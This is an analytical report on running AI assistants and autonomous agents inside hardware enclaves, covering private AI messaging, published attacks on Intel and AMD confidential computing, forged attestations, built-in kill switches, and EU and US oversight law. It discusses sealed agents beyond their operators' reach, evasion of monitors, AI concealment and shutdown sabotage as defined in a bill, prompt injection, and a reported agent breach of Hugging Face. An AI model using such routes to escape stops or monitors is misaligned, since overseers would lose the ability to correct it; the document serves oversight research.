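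The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, doubts that running AI in an enclave on a company's server resolves the conflict between AI and private messaging (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*). Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp rest on the assumption that only the people in a conversation can read it, and end-to-end encryption helps guarantee mathematically that the company running the app can't. AI features make it less clear who can read a conversation. Portnoy and Klosowski worry more about features that need a company's server than about those that run entirely on a phone.

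*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a summary of an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It recommends that people who want AI in their chats run it on their own devices.

Meta concedes part of this in its published case for the service. It says that Private Processing relies on different technology from end-to-end encryption. It offers the service for tasks that such encryption doesn't allow and that phones are too weak to handle. Will Cathcart, who runs WhatsApp, nevertheless called the protection "the equivalent" of end-to-end encryption, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted. Meta also makes the features optional and lets users keep their messages out of them, which partly meets the EFF's separate demand for an accessible way to turn off AI access.

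The EFF has good reason to distinguish the two guarantees, because an enclave depends on the chip and the provider's software as well as on mathematics. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw, which Meta addressed, that could have let an attacker divert users' messages to a fake server. But weaknesses like this don't help with oversight, since a company that means to keep its promise can't plan to break into its own service to investigate complaints.

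Running the AI on the phone avoids the server, but an agent there may be able to read other apps. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, reported that Signal had added a barrier against agents reading private chats and turned it on by default.

### Transcripts as surveillance and as evidence

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, said in an interview that AI companies usually look for misuse by having software score users' conversations and sending the worst ones to human reviewers (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). He considers this larger and more efficient than any earlier system of mass surveillance. He has a long record of working on privacy, but he also has a commercial interest in the argument because he runs Confer, a chatbot service whose conversations he says he can't read.

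Reviewers can't read a transcript that the enclave never releases. In May 2026 Meta introduced Incognito Chat, which runs its assistant inside Private Processing and saves nothing. According to MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026), Cathcart said the assistant has built-in guardrails and will refuse requests that seem harmful or illegal.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, saw a risk that nobody would be accountable for the assistant's replies, but he still thought people's questions to an AI should stay private because some are very personal. MyJoyOnline noted that families had brought wrongful death lawsuits against AI companies, and raised the concern that nobody can retrieve disappeared messages. If the assistant gave someone dangerous advice, a court might have no record of it, and the company might never learn that its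 guardrails had failed.

Marlinspike would prefer companies to monitor their models instead of their users. Companies would train narrow models, each to detect one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check their general-purpose models. They could do much of this without reading private messages, by testing their models on invented conversations. But some faults appear only in real use, perhaps after weeks of contact with one distressed person. To catch those, the narrow model has to process the same private text as the model it checks. If the narrow model runs inside the enclave, the company has to decide what it may report outside.

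### What can leave without the transcript

The most private option is to report nothing and block bad replies. Google's service sends each reply through what it calls AI Safety Modules, which also run in enclaves. These modules check replies against Google's policies and look for copyrighted material, according to Anderson and colleagues. In a review for Meta, NCC Group (2025) examined WhatsApp's message summary system, including an "Output Guard" model.

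A filter's verdict can itself reveal sensitive information, such as that someone's messages were flagged for self-harm. Meta therefore designed Private Processing so that its staff can't work out any classifying model's verdicts, even from the amount of traffic the model receives. The filter can stop a reply but can't alert anyone, so someone who rewords a harmful request fifty times may look to staff like any other busy user. The company also can't collect the filter's mistakes to improve it.

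The companies can still limit how many requests a person makes. Google's servers check that a device hasn't asked for too many tokens, then sign a token without seeing it. The user later presents the token, which proves that the device passed the check but doesn't reveal which device it was. This helps against automated flooding of the service, but not against a single harmful conversation.

The reviews of these services rarely measure how well the filters work. NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system, looking mainly for ways that private data could leak or attackers could disrupt the service. Its review doesn't show what share of harmful replies the AI Safety Modules catch. Such filters can be unreliable, as Jin and colleagues found with theirs. A provider that can't review the harmful replies its filters miss would need to test the filters thoroughly before launch.

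Summary statistics tell the company more. Meta uses them for a WhatsApp feature that detects scams on the user's phone. Meta explains that an enclave processes signals about how well the detector is working and releases only anonymous totals with differential privacy, which means adding random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The standard definition requires that

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

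Here M is the method that produces the statistic, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one person, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε limits how much one person can change the odds of any result, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

One common method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε to a count. If ε is 0.5, the published count is typically off by about two. The company would easily notice a bad update that misled 3,000 people, but if the update misled only three, the count would look much the same as if it had misled nobody. The method is therefore better at detecting widespread faults than rare ones, even if the rare ones are more serious.

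Users can also report faults themselves. WhatsApp lets a user create a report on their own phone containing what they sent to Private Processing, the reply, and the attestation of the enclaves that handled it. The user could give this report to a researcher or a lawyer. But Meta leaves these reports off by default, and they omit messages that are no longer available. A user whom the assistant has misled may also not realise that anything went wrong, and people who are misusing the assistant have no reason to report themselves.

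Researchers can look for faults without any user's data by sending the system invented requests and studying how it handles them. Apple publishes its server software and provides a simulated server for testing it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes rewards for finding accidental leaks and other privacy failures. This testing may uncover a fault that affects everyone, but it won't show what happened in a particular conversation.

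### From answering requests to acting for days

These services mostly answer one request at a time, which makes it easier to accept that the operator can't inspect what they do. They delete the user's data afterwards, so a mistake in one conversation doesn't carry over into the next. A person usually reads each reply and can ignore a bad one. An agent that works for days keeps notes, may build on its own errors, and often acts before anyone has read its reasoning.

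The providers are moving towards agents. Apple extended its service to Google's data centres partly for "agentic tool-use". The contents list of Apple's updated security guide, which the tracking site ConductAtlas copied, describes a "Multi-Turn Agent" that uses tools over a lasting connection and carries limited information from one request to the next. Incognito Chat has less continuity, since closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and erases its context, as TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* explains.

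An operator can see more of an assistant's work when the assistant uses tools. To get current information, Meta's model writes a search query that leaves the enclave unencrypted and passes through Meta's servers to a search company, without the user's identity attached. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries, and lets the user see every query. An agent uses tools constantly, so its operator could learn far more from the outside than Meta can about a chat, though using tools also gives the agent more ways to do harm.

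Meta's defence against prompt injection wouldn't work for such an agent. According to the white paper, planted instructions can't expose a user's messages to outsiders because the features don't share data with anyone else. Web search is a partial exception, and Meta says its limit of five queries helps reduce the risk. An agent with a mailbox and a wallet has to send messages and money to other people, and five queries would be far too few for days of research.

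Differential privacy also works badly for overseeing a single agent, because it hides the contribution of any one individual. The operator could still use it to collect statistics about the agent's customers, if there were enough of them.

Meta's approach to logging would carry over better to an agent. An operator could write the agent's code to export a record of every payment and tool call but withhold the text of private messages, and anyone dealing with the agent could check that rule through attestation. Omega's log of tool calls and policy decisions is similar. An operator who wanted to see everything could have the enclave send full transcripts encrypted to the operator's own key. People who wrote to the agent would then lose their privacy from the operator, but they could find this out in advance.

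The operator has to choose what to export before knowing what will go wrong. Apple's rules forbid widening staff access to a running server, and Meta has to release a new version to change its text filters. This matters little for an assistant, because it keeps almost nothing between requests. But the operator may need to examine an agent's faulty memory, and a new version with better logging may not be able to unlock it.

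## Whether the hardware keeps its promise

An enclave hides information from an operator only while the enclave works. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves by reading protected memory, altering it, or forging the attestation that identifies the program inside. A break might therefore let an operator regain access to a sealed agent, but it might also give someone else access or leave customers dealing with a different agent from the one they checked.

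Chip makers publish threat models that state which attackers they have tried to keep out. Intel and AMD aim to stop a host who controls the server's software, but not someone who tampers with the hardware. Their replies to researchers are mostly consistent with these threat models, as the table shows for five attacks made public between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Attack | Access the attacker needed | What failed | Makers' position |
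|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the server | Secrecy of keys on Intel and AMD, in some cases including keys that sign attestations | No fix, because physical attacks are out of scope |
| Fabricked | Control of the host's software | Secrecy and integrity of memory, and attestation, on AMD | AMD listed fixes |
| DDRop | Control of the host's software and one brief visit | Freshness of memory on Intel and AMD, and also secrecy, integrity and attestation on Intel TDX | Both makers exclude physical attacks |
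| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine | Secrecy and integrity of memory, and attestation, on AMD | AMD listed fixes, the last of them planned for December 2026 or later |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | Secrecy of some data on AMD | AMD listed fixes, most of them due by November 2026 |

### Attacks that need a visit to the server

Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. They attached a device to a server's memory and recovered cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. In some cases, according to The Hacker News (2025), these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. Two attacks from the preceding weeks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked on systems with DDR4, an older kind of memory. TEE.fail was the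 first to work on DDR5, the kind in current servers.

Someone who has an attestation key can sign a report for any program, including one that has never run in an enclave. A customer who checked the signature, the measurement and the firmware version would find nothing wrong. SecurityWeek reported that attackers could also use the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors and run AI workloads with no enclave. An operator could then claim that a model was running in an enclave when it wasn't.

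Neither maker offered a fix. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans none because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

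DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026 by a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, is cheaper than TEE.fail and does more. TEE.fail needed bulky equipment that slowed the server's memory, which made the attack easier to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses a small circuit board that is built from $159 of parts and runs at the memory's full speed. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs one short visit to install the board, after which the attack runs entirely in software.

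The guarantee that failed is freshness, the assurance that memory holds the latest value written to it. Intel and AMD left it out so they could encrypt the large memories of cloud servers. The processor can therefore confirm that data is encrypted but not that it is current. An agent on such a machine might keep working from an old account balance or a withdrawn instruction. The gap affects Intel TDX, the server version of Intel SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP on machines with DDR5 memory, but not everyday laptops and phones.

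The consequences were worst on Intel TDX. The team read and altered another virtual machine's memory, and the victim kept running with its attestation unchanged. They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, so that it passed remote attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team showed the attacks on a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode. The forged measurement also worked in the optional mode with stronger integrity checks, so an operator who chose that mode would better protect the agent's secrets, but a forged measurement could still deceive the operator's customers.

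De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about the attack before publishing. It needs physical access, and both companies had already excluded such attacks. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declined to fix an earlier attack by people with access to a server's motherboard. But AMD has not applied the exclusion rigidly. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it called another physical attack out of scope and still issued fixes, some in December 2025. That attack could have let someone run their own code on the chip's security processor. A maker can sometimes repair firmware after a physical attack, but restoring freshness would probably require a different memory design.

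The exclusion matters more for sealed agents than for ordinary cloud customers. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine mainly worries about the cloud company's software and staff, and the company has a reputation to protect and uses locks and cameras. The developer of a sealed agent wants to prove that it can't get in itself. If the developer also keeps the server, the enclave has to keep out someone with physical access to the hardware.

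tee_hee_he ran on a single Intel TDX machine that its builders could unplug. Its followers could check the code, but Intel had never promised to keep out someone who could open up the server. This doesn't mean the builders interfered. But if they could reach the hardware, the proof that no human could post from the account depended partly on their leaving it alone.

### Attacks by a host using software

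Software attacks by the host are harder for a chipmaker to dismiss, because confidential virtual machines are meant to prevent them. Researchers at ETH Zurich have broken this protection on AMD's chips more than once. In April they disclosed Fabricked, an attack that gave a malicious host full access to protected memory without alerting the customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The attack could also forge attestations. AMD acknowledged the flaw in some chips based on Zen 5, its recent processor design, and listed fixes in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*.

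The Mior attack followed in November. According to *Mior* (2026), it is a software-only attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. Nobody has to tamper with the server's circuits, but the attacker does have to control the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card. The host of a rented server would normally control both, and the paper notes that AMD's own threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted.

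All 1,000 of the researchers' attempts to access a virtual machine's memory succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The tests used a single Zen 5 processor with a BIOS the team had modified. The team thinks the two previous processor designs may also be vulnerable but could not test them. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced reports describing a harmless one. Both attacks worked despite ciphertext hiding, a newer AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading memory even in encrypted form. TEE.fail had also worked against that feature.

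Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week, leaks data but does not alter anything or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software could recover parts of a protected virtual machine's state and some of the processor's internal code. The team obtained a disk-encryption key, although it had changed the test machine's software to make the key easier to capture. If an agent keeps its memory on an encrypted disk, leaking that key could be as serious as leaking the memory itself, because the host already has the disk.

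AMD accepted both reports. It listed firmware for Mior and microcode (low-level processor instructions) for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. It planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, with fixes for embedded chips to come later. Customers get the BIOS update from their server's maker. An operator who rents a server can't install that update, so the operator's protection against a malicious host depends on that host installing it.

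Relying parties that know about the flaw can protect themselves by refusing any machine whose attested firmware predates the fix. This check does not protect against TEE.fail, which took keys from machines that were already up to date.

The makers' promises also exclude some software attacks. In *SNPeek*, AMD responded to a toolkit that measures how much a hypervisor can infer from side channels, and classed all the techniques in that work as known, documented and out of scope. A host might therefore learn something about a sealed agent without breaking any guarantee AMD had given.

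Intel has also had software flaws. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 11 November that Intel and AMD had published more than 50 notices covering over 200 vulnerabilities. These included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and fixes for some of the vulnerabilities were still pending or unavailable. Most of the vulnerabilities did not involve enclaves, but an agent meant to run untouched for years would still need many updates. Its host could install firmware updates, but possibly nobody could fix a flaw in the agent's own sealed code.

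Laboratory demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often it happens in practice. SecurityWeek thought StackWarp, another attack on SEV-SNP, was unlikely to be used against a real target. The likely attackers would be rogue employees of a cloud provider or skilled intruders in its systems. That estimate applies better to an ordinary cloud customer than to someone who deposits money with an agent whose developer runs the server, because the developer has both the access and a motive.

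### Genuine attestations and redirected connections

An outsider can be deceived even if the chip has no flaw. A customer who checks an attestation learns that a genuine enclave is running the right program somewhere, but also needs to know that the encrypted connection ends inside that enclave and not on another machine. Software usually handles this by adding attestation to TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic.

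In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection while the two sides are still setting it up. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. All seven failed because an attacker could relay a genuine attestation from one machine to a client connected to another, and the client would accept it.

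One of the seven combines the client's random challenge with the server's public key. The shopping agent's customer checked a hash of exactly these two values before sending a card number. That check fails if the attacker has the enclave's temporary private key, and CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* describes the attack on one product as depending on such a key. Sardar and colleagues argue that an attacker could get the key without physical access, for instance if faulty software generated a predictable one.

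That condition narrows the finding, because a stranger on the network can't redirect connections meant for a sound enclave that has kept its key secret. But people use enclaves partly to limit the damage when something else goes wrong, and a single leaked temporary key shouldn't let another machine impersonate the enclave.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported in July that the affected systems included Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, was affected in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. Its developers published a notice in March, and Edgeless Systems published one at the end of July. Privasys, another supplier, retired its vulnerable method in early September and began attesting after the connection is in place, as Sardar and colleagues recommend.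 At that point they still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

They rank the problem above most flaws in the hardware and conclude that attested connections are among the weakest links in confidential computing. The Cocos AI flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, while Fabricked scored 5.9 and TEE.fail has no score. The comparison with TEE.fail is misleading, because the lack of a score doesn't indicate how much damage it can do. The comparison with Fabricked is fairer, but the scale combines several factors, and an attack with a lower score can still give a host complete access to an agent's memory.

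Redirection also harms a different group, the agent's customers, by exposing what they send, such as card numbers or private messages, and letting an impostor answer them. It doesn't give access to the real agent's memory or wallet, so it wouldn't help an operator inspect or repair the agent.

### Who gains from a break

All five attacks in the table start from control of the machine, not from a customer's hosting account. If the firm with the faulty payments agent keeps the server in its office, and the server has one of these flaws, the firm could in principle regain the three powers it lost by sealing the agent. It could recover the wallet key, which only the agent held, before switching the agent off. It could also find out why the agent had made the wrong payments. With an attack that alters memory, it might even correct the fault.

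The firm gets none of this if the same agent runs on a rented server. The cloud company's staff, or an intruder in its systems, could read the wallet key and so gain the access to the agent that the developer had given up. If they used the key, the firm would see a validly signed payment to an unknown address and could not tell whether the agent had made it. The risk is greater if the agent is spread over several companies' machines and each machine holds the key, because any one of the hosts could steal it.

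Forged attestations harm more people. Suppose a trading agent's published code caps each payment at $1,000, and depositors check the agent's measurement before sending money. A dishonest operator who could forge that measurement might run a version with no cap, and the depositors would still see the approved measurement and trust the agent. A key-release service that relied only on the measurement could also give the real agent's secrets to the altered program.

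Oversight by outsiders also depends on attestation. Omega's logs, the guardrail proofs that Jin and colleagues designed, and the audited test scores of Schnabl and colleagues are reliable only if attestation identifies the program correctly. If a host can forge it, an auditor might be reading the records of a monitor that never ran. Grigor and colleagues' Web Proofs would be less vulnerable to this, since they don't need an enclave.

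Publicly known attacks also hurt honest operators, because a valid report from a vulnerable machine no longer shows whether the operator interfered with the agent. An operator who has never touched the hardware can't prove it and must again ask people for their trust.

### Whether a break restores oversight

These attacks arguably return some control to people. If the person responsible for an agent holds a vulnerable server, the "incapacitation gap" that worries Hu and Rong may be smaller than it looks. De Meulemeester and colleagues list law enforcement and governments that compel access among the possible routes to a machine. A court could order a host to hand over a server, and specialists might then read the agent's notes and prompts. The cost of DDRop's parts would not deter anyone. Claims that a sealed agent is beyond every human's reach are therefore too strong, at least on current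 hardware.

Possible access still falls well short of oversight. The people in these projects attacked test machines, sometimes specially prepared ones, and none of them tried to examine or repair an AI agent. Even a perfect copy of an agent's memory would show its notes and keys, but not why the model made a decision.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. The enclave keeps no record of the intrusion, and on Intel TDX the victim's attestation looked the same afterwards. If a developer used a break to delete a false memory, depositors couldn't tell the repair from preparation for a theft. The developer would also lack any previously agreed authority to intervene. A court order would provide authority and a record of the seizure, but somebody else could already have used the same flaw.

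A break also makes it harder to tell who did what. Followers could previously attribute a post to the attested program, but after a break the host might have written it, and an operator accused of fraud could blame the host or the agent. Sardar and colleagues warn that, for AI agents, attestation "should not be equated with governability". In their view, people who rely on an agent also need to know that someone can be held responsible for its actions and that meaningful intervention remains possible. A break may make intervention easier, but it weakens the evidence needed to assign responsibility.

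A forged measurement gives the machine's owner much the same power as the "owner override" that critics of Trusted Computing once asked for, except that customers don't know the owner has it. For most agents, breaking the enclave is better described as giving the host control than as restoring oversight. It does both only if the host is also the operator, acts honestly, and can somehow convince others of that.

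An operator can't rely on such access either, because makers repair the flaws they accept responsibility for. To keep using Mior, an operator would have to leave AMD's update off the server. The agent would then be open to every other attacker with the same access, and careful customers would refuse to deal with a machine that reported old firmware. TEE.fail and DDRop may stay usable for longer, since the makers don't promise to stop physical attacks, but an operator who can't get to the server can't use them.

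## Who should hold the power to intervene

Since an operator can't count on breaking into a sealed agent, the developer has to build any dependable way to stop or repair it into its code from the start. If only the operator can use that mechanism, outsiders again have to rely on the person they wanted the enclave to keep out, but if nobody can use it, faults go uncorrected. Hu and colleagues, who interviewed builders about this problem, argue that locking an agent in an enclave can worsen the harm from its bad decisions, especially without a kill switch, and they call for "flexible fail-safes".

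An enclave protects a stop rule as firmly as it protects the rest of the program, so using one doesn't settle who should hold the power to intervene. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong explain that blockchains work similarly: nobody can change or end a smart contract, not even the person who deployed it, unless its design gives someone that ability. A developer who leaves out a stop rule is therefore also making a choice about power, because final control then falls to whoever can unplug the machine.

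Hu and Rong use the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority, a recognised right to do something, and control, the ability to do it with or without that right. A host who can cut the power has control over an agent. A stop written into published code can give someone authority as well as control, because customers can read the rule before they send money.

A built-in stop poses much less risk to outsiders than the "owner override" that critics of Trusted Computing wanted, because the stop is part of the measured code and the attestation remains true. The developer can also design the stop so that whoever holds it can only halt the agent.

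### Five ways to build in a stop

Developers can give the power to one person, a group or a community, or they can leave it to a timer or an automatic rule.

| Arrangement | How fast it works | Who could abuse it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key-holder | Minutes, once the holder notices a fault | The holder, or a thief with the key | That one key can stop the agent, but not who has copies of it |
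| Several key-holders who must agree | As long as it takes to reach and convince enough of them | Holders who collude, or a thief with enough keys | How many keys the code requires, but not whether different people hold them |
| Community vote | Usually days or longer | Anyone who can buy enough votes | The count, if it is on a public blockchain, but not who is behind each wallet |
| Recovery after a fixed time | Not before the set date | Whoever receives the credentials | The date, and what the program will release |
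| Automatic rule | As soon as the condition is met | Anyone who can influence the figure that triggers it | The rule, and the figure if it is public |

Sharing the power to stop an agent among several people can make it both safer and more dependable. Suppose an agent has five key-holders and any three can stop it. If each holder has a 5% chance of having their key stolen, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get at least three keys is about 0.1%. If each holder is out of reach 20% of the time, there is a 6% chance that too few can respond, compared with 20% for a single holder. But these figures assume that the holders are independent, which an attestation can't confirm, because one person could own all five keys even if the code requires three signatures.

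A community vote spreads the power further but is slow. Ethereum's users took about a month to override The DAO in 2016. Spore.fun held votes on the design of new agents, but Hu and Rong write in *Spore in the Wild* that participants did not intervene directly in a running one. If votes come with tokens, voters also have a financial interest in the agent and may vote to keep it running even if it misbehaves. The people it harms may have no vote.

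The seven-day recovery built into tee_hee_he had the opposite weakness, because nobody could speed it up. Followers had a firm promise for a known period, but the recovery would be too slow for an urgent fault. The faulty payments agent described earlier would empty its wallet five days before a seven-day recovery took effect. Shutting the program down early could also prevent the recovery, since the program has to be running on the seventh day to release anything.

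### Spore.fun's automatic rule

Spore.fun had a rule that could stop an agent without a human decision. It ended any agent whose token didn't reach $500,000 by a deadline. Hu and Rong give 14 days as an example of the deadline and say that a failed agent's leftover money would go to a communal treasury. Chaffer and colleagues describe the rule differently, saying that an agent "dies" when its token's value falls below a certain level and that its money returns to the parent agent.

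The difference matters for oversight. A deadline tests an agent once, early in its life, so an agent that passes could behave badly afterwards without triggering the rule. A minimum value would apply for as long as the agent ran. Either version is only as good as the figure it relies on, which was the token's fully diluted valuation:

valuation = latest price × total number of tokens that can ever exist

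If an agent issues a billion tokens, their total market value reaches $500,000 when the price reaches a twentieth of a cent. Most of the tokens don't have to trade at that price, so a small group of buyers could keep the agent running, and a small group of sellers could shut it down under the minimum-value version.

The experiment gives reasons to doubt that an agent's market value tracks the harm it does. The first generation of agents died because automated traders ruined early launches, not because of anything the agents did. One developer told Hu and Rong that a lot of money went into the tokens of the offspring Adam and Eve almost as soon as they appeared, because the market was "so hot". The agents had hardly had time to do anything good or bad by then.

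Bad behaviour can raise a token's value. Truth Terminal attracted attention with provocative and absurd posts, and Hu and Rong report that a token associated with it peaked at a value of $1 billion. A rule that ends agents unless they attract buyers will tend to favour agents that promote themselves aggressively.

If an agent squanders its token holders' money, they are likely to sell their tokens, and the falling price could trigger a shutdown. But they have little reason to sell if it defames or cheats someone who owns none of its tokens. A general fall in cryptocurrency prices could also shut down agents that had done nothing wrong.

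Spore.fun's makers designed the rule to drive evolution, not to prevent harm. Phala describes it as a survival mechanism based on profitability, and it worked as one. An automatic rule meant for safety would need a trigger more closely tied to the harm. For example, the payments agent could stop paying whenever its daily total reached twice the usual amount, which would limit the loss even if nobody was watching. Someone could deliberately trigger such a rule with a flood of invoices, so a person would still have to decide when payments should resume.

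### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The law may narrow an operator's choices. The European Union's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and some AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Posting jokes on X is not a listed use, and paying a firm's suppliers probably isn't either.

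The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, who uses it professionally "under its authority". These correspond roughly to the developer and the operator. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

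Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Under the earlier timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already in service on the starting date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Nobody can change the design of a fully sealed agent, so one launched before that date might stay exempt from these duties for as long as it ran. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

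Suppose a recruitment firm deploys a new agent after the rules take effect. The agent runs in an enclave, screens applications and emails the rejections itself. The table's first column paraphrases the legal text. The other two columns are inferences, and no court has ruled on these duties yet.

| Duty in the legal text | Inference: sealed agent with no stop and no reports | Inference: agent with a built-in stop and a readable log |
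|---|---|---|
| Overseers can monitor the system and detect faults (Article 14) | Probably not met, since the firm may hear of a fault only through complaints | Met if the log contains enough to reveal a fault |
| Overseers can disregard, override or reverse its output (Article 14) | Met only for rejections the firm finds out about | Met if the firm can review rejections and correct them |
| Overseers can interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state (Article 14) | Doubtful if the firm can only cut the power, and not met if other companies run the machines | Met if the firm's own overseers can use the stop |
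| The deployer suspends use if the system presents a risk (Article 26) | Possible if the firm can cut off the supply of applications | Met |
| The deployer keeps logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26) | Arguably nothing to keep, because the firm controls no logs | Met if the firm stores the log |

An operator who owned the server could argue that the power switch is a stop button, but the system is also required to stop in a safe state. Cutting the power could leave some applicants without an answer, and the firm with the payments agent would lose its wallet. A built-in pause would fit the text better, because it could halt payments or emails while keeping the program running and the keys intact.

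The provider has some room to argue, because Article 14 calls for oversight measures that match the risk and for powers that are "appropriate and proportionate". That might justify leaving out a stop function in a system that only gives advice, which a recruiter can ignore, but the omission would be harder to justify in an agent that acts by itself.

An operator also seems to remain the deployer of an agent it has sealed, though it might claim that the agent isn't used "under its authority". The recruitment firm chose the agent, supplies the applications and benefits from the work, and it can give up technical control without giving up authority. Even if the operator's claim succeeded, the agent's provider would still have a duty to design it for oversight.

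The choice of stop also affects compliance. A key held by the firm's trained staff fits both articles well. A shared key probably does too, if enough of the holders are the firm's own overseers. A vote among token holders leaves the decision to people the firm never trained or appointed, and with a timer or automatic rule, nobody can step in when needed. An operator could add any of these to a human stop, but they would probably not satisfy the law on their own.

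### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no equivalent duty in force, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create one for the largest AI companies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, on 23 July. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, starting in January, which should help him do so.

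The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to write rules for companies that operate an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. The rules would cover only companies that offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

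These companies would have to keep the technical ability to do four things: stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which can be any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
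- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, and the department must verify that the company obeyed. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

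The description above comes from the bill's text, but how the bill would apply to sealed agents is inference. It would directly cover very few of their operators, because none of the projects described here seems likely to earn $500 million a year. It could still affect many of these agents through their model suppliers. An agent like tee_hee_he, which used an outside model, could lose access to that model if a covered supplier suspended its account.

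An agent that runs an open model inside its own enclave could escape, because it has no model supplier to cut it off and its operator would earn too little to be covered by the bill. The Secretary must consider how companies release model weights when updating the bill's definitions each year, so the department might be able to close this gap.

A covered company couldn't lawfully run a sealed agent that it had no way to stop. If the agent ran on the company's own servers, cutting the power might be enough, because the bill, unlike Article 14, doesn't require a safe halt. Suspending one user or one pattern of use could be harder. Apple and Google have designed their private AI services so that the servers can't link a request to a person, and a company with a similar design might have to block requests on the user's device or turn the service off for everyone.

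The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and its definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing.

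### How others could misuse a compulsory stop

A mechanism that can stop a faulty agent can also stop a useful one. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, attacked the bill as a way for the government to shut down AI "on a whim". TechRepublic (2026), in *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, raised the concern that a government order to shut down a model could disrupt companies that rely on it.

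The bill's text addresses part of this criticism. An order requires a finding that an incident has already happened. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, act in proportion to the incident and report to Congress. The company can ask the department to reconsider and take the case to a federal appeals court. For businesses, the department must consider intermediate measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version, and weigh the risk to critical infrastructure.

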